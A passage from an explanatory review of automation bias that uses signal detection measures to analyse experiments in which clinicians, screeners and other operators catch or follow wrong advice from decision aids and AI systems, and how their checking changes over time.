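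If she does this perfectly, she says yes to 16% of the signals the aid missed and to 0.7% of the non-signals it correctly dismissed. The joint d′ is 3.03, only slightly above the aid's own 2.95. We get the same criterion of 1.72 if we treat the aid's errors as the signal, because in this symmetrical case she overrides 16% of all wrong advice and 0.7% of all right advice. This agreement depends on her mistakes being independent of the aid's, which they may not be in practice. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person who settled disagreements agreed with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of cases where it was wrong. This suggests the AI tended to fail on cases that people also found hard. An operator's d′ for ordinary defects may therefore overstate how well she would catch the aid's errors.

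Earlier experiments had found that people shift their criterion toward the aid's verdict, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, point out that this does not prove people use a contingent criterion, since any strategy that makes them tend to agree with the aid would look similar. They compared people's performance with seven models. The third column below gives each model's predicted d′ for an operator with an unaided d′ of 1.5 and an aid that is right 93% of the time. The last column gives the average of the model's predicted d′ minus the participants' d′, so a positive number means that people did worse than the model.

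| Model | How the operator decides | Predicted d′ | Prediction minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages her evidence and the aid's, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages them with equal weights | 3.15 | 0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, set optimally | Shifts her criterion by the right amount after each verdict | 3.03 | 0.69 |
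| No/no | Says no only if she and the aid both say no | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more sensitive | 2.95 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers to the aid's verdict in a random 93% of cases | 2.80 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | 2.09 | −0.27 |

Optimal weighting gives a joint d′ of √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²), which here is √(1.5² + 2.95²), and uniform weighting gives (1.5 + 2.95)/√2. Both methods require the aid to report how strong its evidence is. For the coin flip, the joint hit rate is the average of the operator's 77% and the aid's 93%, and the false-alarm rate is the average of 23% and 7%. The no/no rule does worse than deferring to the aid when the operator's d′ is 1.5, but better for Bartlett and McCarley's participants, whose unaided d′ was about 2.

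Participants judged whether blue or orange dominated in images of random dots, where each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and learned after every image whether they had been correct. In the first experiment (40 people), the aid gave a verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second (37 people), it gave only the verdict. In the third (36 people), it gave both again, and participants had a score that rose or fell by five points on each image.

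The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, well short of what was possible. There was no sign that people used the numbers for strength of evidence, since they did no better with them than without. The score made no clear difference either. In all three experiments, accepting every verdict from the aid would have given a higher average d′ than people achieved by combining it with their own judgement, though in the third the difference just missed the threshold Bartlett and McCarley had set for a credible difference.

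Probability matching came closest to the observed d′, but people do not seem to have followed that strategy, because it predicts much larger criterion shifts after each verdict than they made. Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible models and found two that did about equally well. In one, people use a contingent criterion but shift it too little. Their average criterion was −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and 0.60 after a "no", when −1.19 and 1.19 would have been best. In the other, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, chosen at random, and the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across people.

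Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent criterion because they find it unlikely that people have no common tendency at all. This is reasonable, but the data don't settle it. The choice of model affects how to interpret an override rate. If the contingent criterion is right, an operator is more likely to override when her own evidence is strong, so she should catch obvious errors much more often than subtle ones. If she defers at random, stronger evidence makes her more likely to disagree with the aid, but no more likely to override it once she disagrees. Bartlett and McCarley suggest comparing the models on signals of different strengths.

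These participants relied on the aid too little for the best accuracy, requiring about half as much evidence as they should have before overriding it. This is a good reason not to assume that every operator with a reliable aid relies on it too much. It is weak evidence about operators who have used an aid for months, because the participants had at most about an hour's practice, met an error about once every 14 images, and received immediate feedback each time.

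A later experiment (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*) gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's discrimination, but performance fell far short of the best possible with those aids. The 60% aid did not improve discrimination, yet people came close to the best performance possible with it. This is because an operator should give almost no weight to an aid that is barely better than chance, so people who tend to disregard aids look efficient when the aid is poor. In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) also presented the aid's judgement as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions, but performance remained highly inefficient in every format.

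### Compliance and reliance as shifts of criterion

An operator who complies with an alarm, or relies on its silence, may look the same from outside as one who has checked for herself. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, deal with this by measuring how the operator behaves when she has no aid:

compliance = c without the aid − c after an alert

reliance = c after no alert − c without the aid

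Suppose a luggage screener is looking for threats in bags. The signal is a threat, so a lower criterion means she is more willing to search. Her criterion is 0.2 without an aid, −0.5 after an alert and 0.6 when there is no alert, so her compliance is 0.7 and her reliance is 0.4. A screener who ignored the aid would score 0 on both, however many bags he searched.

Wiczorek and colleagues asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits. The students alternated between blocks of 40 images without an aid and blocks of 100 in which a red or green light indicated whether the digit was present. The lights differed in how often red was right and how often green was right. In principle, a person's response to each color should depend only on how often that color is right.

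Compliance was roughly as it should be, with no significant difference between people whose green light was right 75% of the time and people whose green light was right 95% of the time. Reliance, however, varied with the accuracy of the red light, although it should not have. Among people whose green light was right 90% of the time, those whose red light was right 95% of the time relied on the green light, and those whose red light was right 75% of the time did not. Wiczorek and colleagues cannot say why false alarms led people to stop using the green light, but they suggest that people may fear misses more or may attend more closely to alerts. The "silent" state in this experiment was a visible green light, so the result may not carry over to an alarm that gives no sign when it detects nothing.

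People using the aid again performed worse than the aid would have alone. With the better lights, they reached a d′ of 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second, but always obeying the lights would have given 3.03. This agrees with Bartlett and McCarley's results, which came from a different task and laboratory, though people in both studies had feedback after every decision.

### When the estimates mislead

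The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for right and wrong advice. This may well be false, because some of an aid's errors are glaring and others are nearly invisible. Suppose the evidence for wrong advice varies one and a half times as much, and the inspector catches 70% of errors and overrides 10% of right advice in month 1, as before. If she then raises her threshold until she overrides only 2% of right advice, she should still catch 50% of the errors, and the formula would give a d′ of 2.06. She actually caught 40% in month 8, so she would have become less able to recognise errors, although her calculated d′ was the same in both months. A researcher can test the assumption by asking operators how confident they are in each decision, which yields several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates instead of one.

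A more awkward case for measuring complacency is an operator who sometimes does not look. Suppose that the inspector judges as well as in month 1 whenever she examines a part, but she examines only four parts in seven and accepts the advice on the rest. She will catch 40% of the errors, just as in month 8, and override about 54 right recommendations. Her calculated d′ is 1.33 and her c is 0.92, so she appears to have become both less sensitive and more reluctant, when in fact she has merely stopped looking at some of the parts. The number of needless overrides offers a clue, since three explanations for the same 20 caught errors predict different numbers:

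| Explanation | Right advice overridden, of 950 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised her criterion | 19 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Examines four parts in seven | 54 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Recognises errors less well | 95 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

These are pure cases, though, and a mixture of the first and third could easily produce the numbers in the second row. A direct record of whether she opens the images would therefore be much better evidence.

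Rates of 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, which Bartlett and McCarley applied, is to add half a case to each of the four cells. An inspector who catches all of 50 errors then has a hit rate of 50.5/51, or 99.0%, while one who catches all of 5 has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 91.7%. If both have the same needless override rate, the first inspector's d′ is 0.95 higher only because she met more errors. The catch rates of Chen and colleagues' models were so close to 100% that small differences in d′ between conditions also mean little.

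Estimates are also less precise when there are few errors. With 50 errors a month, the 95% margin for the change in the inspector's d′ between months 1 and 8 is about ±0.55, so the data are compatible with a fall from 1.8 to below 1.3. Her criterion rose by an estimated 0.77, with a margin of about ±0.28, so there is little doubt that it rose if the model is correct. With only 5 errors a month, even that rise would be uncertain, which is one reason to plant errors deliberately.

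If none of the advice is wrong, there is no catch rate, so nobody can calculate d′ or c for overrides. The needless override rate determines only the sum c + d′/2, which is 2.05 for an operator who overrides 2% of right advice. She would catch 83% of errors if her d′ were 3 and her c were 0.55, but only 2% if her d′ were 0 and her c were 2.05. If her needless override rate falls while the aid is still always right, she may have become better at recognising good advice or less willing to question any of it.

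## What people do when the advice is wrong

Since the 1990s, experimenters have given people wrong advice and nearly always found that people follow some of it. Their estimates of how many decisions the wrong advice makes worse range from a fraction of a percent to more than half. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they compare and how they count.

In the founding experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Everyone had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People with only the instruments did better at monitoring. Those with the computer missed events when it did not prompt them (omission errors) and followed its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted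 them (commission errors). Skitka and colleagues attributed this to automated cues making people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about all of it, an explanation quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine.

In 2004, a team led by Alberdi tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Clinicians who saw the software's marks detected fewer of the cancers it had failed to mark than clinicians who read the same images without it. This comparison was essential because anyone can miss a faint cancer, even without the software.

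### Errors that the advice causes

Suppose 100 operators receive the same wrong recommendation and 50 follow it. If 30 would have made the same mistake alone, the advice caused only 20 of the errors. An experimenter can estimate that number by giving the case to a similar group without the advice. Comparing the groups shows how many errors the advice caused on balance, but not which operators it misled.

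An experimenter can measure how often wrong advice misleads people by recording their first answers and counting the right ones they change to wrong ones after the advice. But people change some answers on a second look even without advice. Only a group that answers twice without advice can show how often that happens, and few experiments include one.

Some experiments compare only correct advice with wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best known of these, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

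| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences probably overstate the harm, because the right suggestions must have helped some radiologists. If the very experienced group would have rated 65% of the images correctly without suggestions, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* makes the same kind of comparison. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

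Evidence from practice usually has no comparison with people working unaided. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment. It is hard to say how many of those clinicians would have misread the traces without the computer.

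### Pathologists who moved towards the aid's number

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, compared each expert's judgement with and without advice. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimates beside them. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers had not planted these errors. In both rounds, the participants judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown.

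Rosbach and colleagues separate automation bias from anchoring. They count automation bias only when a wrong AI estimate leads a participant to change a right answer to a wrong one. An estimate is right if it falls on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one DNA test requires. Anchoring is any shift towards the AI's number, even if the participant's estimate stays on the same side of 25%.

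With the AI's help, the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when judging whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, and more than half of those changes (38) were from right to wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 aided estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so advice could not have done this kind of harm in those cases. The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harmful adoption of wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 aided observations,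 or 0.2%. The aid was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was 10%.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model in which the final estimate is a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Apart from a constant, this gave

final estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would on average end up at about 29%. If the truth is 20%, her estimate has crossed the 25% line and she has made an error, although she never accepted the AI's answer. A researcher who looked only for experts who copied the AI would miss this error.

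The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. An expert whose first estimate is far off will tend to come closer to the truth on a second attempt. Because the AI's number is often close to the truth as well, she would seem to move towards the AI even if she ignored it. The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The same problem probably explains part of this difference, which would otherwise suggest good judgement about when to follow the AI. The cases where the AI was closer include the experts' worst first estimates, which they would probably have improved on anyway. A group that estimated twice without the AI could show how much of the shift was due to advice.

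### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on the abilities of language models and how to evaluate their output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. The experimenters left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

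Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice in all six cases averaged 84.9%, and doctors given wrong advice in three of them averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group also got the leading diagnosis right more often (90.5% against 76.1%). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the other three.

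This is good evidence that replacing right advice with wrong advice makes trained doctors do worse. It is weaker evidence that wrong advice made them do worse than they would have done alone, because no group worked without the model. Some of the 14-point difference may be due to right advice helping the first group.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the medical texts it cited, judged whether each text supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was right in 87.5% of these cases, so the doctors would have done even better by accepting all of its answers.

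In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and CORA then advised a wrong one. The doctors switched to the wrong answer in 17 of them, which is 35% of the cases in which they could have been misled this way. Rosbach and colleagues would divide by all 736 decisions instead, which gives 2.3%. In six of 473 cases, a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with the right one, which gives a rough indication of how often people drop a right answer for other reasons.

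The doctors were much more willing to follow CORA when they thought a citation supported its advice. In the table, keeping one's own answer counts as an override.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
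| d′ | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.56 | −0.91 |

Doctors needed much more evidence to override CORA when a citation seemed to support it. The difference in c is nearly six times its standard error, if we treat the decisions as independent. The difference in d′ is only 1.3 times its standard error, so there is little evidence that the citations affected how well doctors could tell right advice from wrong.

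Chanda and colleagues warn that a citation may match the subject of a question without showing that the answer is correct, and that this can make a wrong answer look verified. Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reverse. The doctors judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been readier to see support in the text. Separating the two explanations would require randomly pairing right and wrong answers with good and bad citations. The 35% figure also rests on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

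*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors each reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These cues may be a useful safeguard, but they make reliance harder to measure, because when a doctor rejects advice beside a red light, we don't know whether she would have found the error without the warning. The overall score also doesn't separate catching more errors from making better use of sound advice.

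### Noticing an error without acting on it

Operators do not always act on their doubts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured doubts and actions separately. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated the videos alone. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but did not know about these changes.

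The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could partly distinguish the errors from the correct scores. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI's score was correct (17% of cases) as when it was a planted error (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

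The experts had already given their own scores, so an expert who changed nothing had rejected the AI's score, not let an error through. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one, which is only about 11 of 312 ratings. The experts' catch rate is therefore 44% if we count the errors they noticed, and over 95% if we count the final ratings that a planted error did not make worse.

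An unaffected rating doesn't show that the expert noticed the error. At least 35% of the ratings on planted errors came from experts who neither flagged the error nor changed their score. They may have preferred to leave their work alone. This was less helpful when the AI was right, because they left most of their ratings unchanged then too. On the scores without planted errors, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but Dong and colleagues note that practice could explain some of the improvement, because nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI.

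In many workplaces, the aid's output stands unless somebody changes it, so an inspector who doubts it but does nothing accepts the error. In the EduPanel study, an expert who did nothing rejected the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. A test in which operators only have to say whether they agree may therefore overstate how many errors they would correct at work.

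### Why some experiments find too little following

Several experiments suggest that doctors follow language models too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a model in addition to conventional resources. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of its possible benefit.

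*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better when they had an AI's opinion, whether it came before or after their own, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no systematic difference in clinics between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessment, but nobody tested what they would have done with a wrong one.

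Differences in how often the aid is wrong may explain much of the conflict with the trials of wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA gave right advice in 171 cases where the doctor was wrong, and the doctors failed to adopt it in 61 of them (36%). It gave wrong advice in 48 cases where the doctor was right, and the doctors gave in to it in 17 (35%). By count, the doctors' main fault was following CORA too little, but the two rates are almost equal. If the experimenters had chosen questions on which CORA was usually wrong, the same habits would have produced mostly errors of following it too much.

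Doctors have many chances to reject correct advice in a trial that uses a good model's unaltered advice, and many chances to accept wrong advice in a trial where half of the cases contain errors. The first trial could therefore find that doctors follow advice too little and the second that the same doctors follow it too much, and both findings could be correct.

### Ease of checking, expertise and pressure

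How well operators can tell good advice from bad depends partly on how hard the advice is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies AI models rather than people, summarises earlier human experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's output easy to verify compared with doing the task alone. Explanations that do not help people check the advice are less useful. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

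The EduPanel results also fit this account. Experts flagged 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Dong and colleagues had already removed errors that nobody could verify from the video, so the rates for unselected errors might well be lower. One video placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted this when they rated alone, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI detected the error, but if it had not, telling the experts to be more sceptical would hardly have helped.

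People don't always follow advice the right amount, even when they can easily check it. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the dots were in plain view, but people followed the aid too little.

Expertise helps in several of these experiments, and the mammography results give some idea of how. The inexperienced radiologists departed from 20% of the right suggestions and gave the correct rating for 20% of the wrong ones. By this measure, they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones, though they may have rejected some wrong suggestions and chosen another wrong rating. The very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of right suggestions but corrected 45.5% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.8, so they were better at recognising errors and not just more willing to disagree.

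Other results on expertise are harder to interpret. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the most experienced of four groups relied on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its number). The difference is large relative to the average of 0.51, but it covers good advice as well as bad. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, found that more advanced training was strongly protective (an odds ratio of 0.09), though only 20 residents took part. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites evidence that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. Distrust protects an expert when the aid is wrong, but it also makes her less likely to correct her own errors when the aid is right.

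Time pressure had mixed effects on the pathologists. They relied on the AI slightly more under the countdown (0.54 against 0.48), but wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. That difference is only about 1.35 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Of the earlier studies they cite, one found that people depend more on automation when time is short, and another found that they depend on it less.

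A heavy load of other tasks may make operators check advice less, but it cannot be the only cause of automation bias. The radiologists and pathologists in these experiments had only one task, and the wrong advice still misled some of them. Load is the traditional explanation, and most early research was on people who had several things to do at once. We also can't learn much about load in a laboratory from a 10-second countdown, because the pressure there comes from the number of specimens waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues point out.

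## How reliance changes while the advice stays right

An operator may check every recommendation in her first week with an aid and hardly any by the sixth month. A single catch rate for the whole period will not show this change. To observe it, experimenters have to make the aid fail at different times or measure something other than whether operators catch its failures.

### Automation that fails at a constant rate

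In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. For the third task, an automated system watched four meters for faults. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. Participants who left the meters to the system were therefore relying on it in the narrow sense that applies to alarms.

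Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults. For the constant-reliability group, the system detected the same number in every block, 14 (87.5%) for half of the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between the two levels. Everyone knew that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but the experimenters also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

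In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults that the system missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low. In the last two blocks, the system detected nothing, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two similar experiments, with 40 participants in total, in which detection was substantially worse under constant reliability after about 20 minutes.

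The 1992 explanation is that people form an opinion of automation early if it always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it. The results are good evidence that people monitor automation badly when its failure rate never changes, but weaker evidence that they grow more complacent. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the constant-reliability group's detection as remaining low, not as falling, so the gap seems to have widened mainly because the other group got better. The level of reliability also made no difference. People whose system missed seven of the 16 faults in every block did no better than people whose system missed two, and it is hard to believe that anyone thought a system that missed seven was always right.

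In the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, the effect depended on people having other tasks. When they only had to watch the meters, they detected the system's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

### One failure, early or late

In most workplaces, an aid that has been right for a long time fails once, and operators have had no earlier failures to practise on. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal.

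More people with all three tasks caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than when it came in the last 10. The same was true of the simple vigilance task. People who only monitored the engine display caught the failure equally often early and late. People with all three tasks were also worse at catching the automation's failure than people under manual control were at catching engine faults.

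This is better evidence than the earlier experiments gave that operators check an aid less and less while it keeps working. But it isn't an independent replication, because Parasuraman worked on both and the tasks are much the same. We also can't infer much from half an hour in a simulator about how far checking would decline over months, or whether the decline would start over each morning.

### A shift in the evidence people require

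In their word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller found that people with AI recommendations had a lower criterion but similar accuracy. They also measured how the criterion changed over time. They randomly assigned 290 people to five groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the AI's recommendation, the third saw it with an explanation, the fourth saw it and could explore other interpretations, and the fifth could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Everyone judged 10 puzzles in a training phase and 10 in a test phase.

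People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, needed less evidence in the test phase than in training before they said a theme was present (p = 0.0015 and p < 0.0001). People who had no help, and people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, showed no such change.

It is doubtful whether this counts as a drift towards relying on the AI, since the criterion applies to judging the puzzle, not to overriding the AI. Every group also had feedback in the training phase but not in the test phase. Losing it cannot alone explain why only some groups changed, but it may have affected people differently when they had a recommendation to fall back on. The AI was right only 70% of the time, and 10 puzzles are very few for estimating anyone's criterion. The experiment does show that a person's standard of evidence can change within a session (the median participant took 35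 minutes) without a visible change in accuracy.

### Four explanations

An operator who catches fewer errors over time may have moved her attention to other tasks. She may have learned that the aid is seldom wrong, so she demands more evidence before overriding it. She may be saving herself effort, whatever she believes about the aid. Or she may have lost vigilance, so she still looks but takes in less. These explanations predict different changes, although some of the differences are subtle.

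| Explanation | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Checking | What should raise the catch rate again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves to other tasks | Falls overall, but not for cases she examines | Rises overall, but not for cases she examines | Falls when other tasks are busy | Fewer other tasks |
| She learns that errors are rare | Steady as long as she examines every case | Rises | May fall too, if checking no longer seems worth the time | Finding an error |
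| She saves effort | Falls as she examines cases less thoroughly | Rises if overriding takes more work than accepting | Falls most where checking is laborious | Easier checking, or higher stakes |
| She loses vigilance | Falls even for cases she looks at | Rises in the calculation if her threshold stays put while d′ falls | She still looks | A rest |

The flight simulations give some support to the attention-based account, because the effect of constant reliability disappeared when people had no other tasks. But if the constant-reliability group had moved its attention to tracking and fuel management, we would expect it to do those tasks better, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. Either the extra attention didn't help with those tasks, or the participants weren't using it for anything.

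Loss of vigilance cannot fully explain the change in reliance, since people who only watched the engine display did not get worse over 30 minutes. It may still contribute, because people did get worse at the simple vigilance task, where no other task competed for their attention. Learning is hard to reconcile with the 1992 result that the level of reliability made no difference, because people who learned from experience should have watched the less reliable system more closely. None of these experiments varied how much effort checking took, so they provide very little evidence about whether people check less to save effort.

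To separate the explanations, we would need false-alarm rates as well as detection rates. The 1992 report gives detection rates and response times for the meters, but not how often people pressed a key when nothing was wrong. We therefore cannot tell from its results whether the constant-reliability group had a lower d′ or a higher c.

### When catching fewer errors is correct

Of the four explanations, learning is the one under which the operator may be doing nothing wrong. Take an operator who receives 200 outputs in a row and finds out each time that the output was correct. If she began with no idea of the aid's error rate, and considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the rules of probability give her a new expected error rate of

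(errors seen + 1) ÷ (outputs seen + 2) = 1 ÷ 202, or about 0.5%

Suppose an operator's d′ is 1.8 and a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless override. The formula for the best criterion then gives the following results when she believes that 5% of the advice is wrong and when she believes that 0.5% is.

| | Expects 5% errors | Expects 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion (c) | 0.36 | 1.67 |
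| Ideal catch rate | 71% | 22% |
| Ideal needless override rate | 10% | 0.5% |

Her ideal catch rate falls by more than two thirds, although she is as attentive as ever and tells right advice from wrong as well as before. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove a lapse. If the aid's true error rate is 0.5%, 1,000 recommendations contain five errors. With the old criterion she would miss between one and two of them and make about 104 needless overrides. With the new one she would miss about four and make about five needless overrides. If each missed error counts as ten needless overrides, the weighted total falls from 119 to 44. Accepting every recommendation would give a total of 50, so her judgement still helps, but only a little.

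The result depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. If she had started with the confidence of someone who had already seen five errors in 100 outputs, the 200 correct ones would lower her estimate only to 1.7%, and her ideal catch rate would be 47%. To judge whether a catch rate of 22% is a lapse, a researcher needs some idea of what error rate the operator had reason to expect.

A bigger difficulty is that operators often don't find out whether an output was correct. If nobody tells our operator about errors and she notices 70% of them herself, 200 outputs without a noticed error imply an expected error rate of 0.7%. If she notices only 22%, they imply more than 2%. If she treats every output she accepted as correct, she will overestimate the aid's accuracy. She will then check less and notice even fewer errors, which will seem to confirm her opinion.

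The calculation also assumes that she examines every output, when she might reasonably decide not to look at some of them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. He assumes that the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time spent looking. The best checking time is then

checking time = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), or zero if q is below q₀

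q₀ = k ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

where q is the share of drafts with an error and k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In his example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error costs 600 minutes of somebody's time later. That makes q₀ about 0.85%. The best checking time is 8.9 minutes if 5% of drafts contain an error, 4.3 minutes at 2% and less than a minute at 1%. Below 0.85%, checking is not worth the time.

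By this rule, an operator who has seen 200 correct outputs should stop checking, since she expects an error rate of 0.5%. Yet 200 correct outputs are also consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 drafts, all checked and all correct, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. An operator who believes the rate is 0.5% when it is 5% saves 8.9 minutes of checking per draft, but she loses nearly 16 minutes overall once we include the effect of missed errors.

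The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters. Lijo tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. People are unlikely to follow a logarithm exactly, but the model is useful for setting a standard for checking.

### Measures that need no errors

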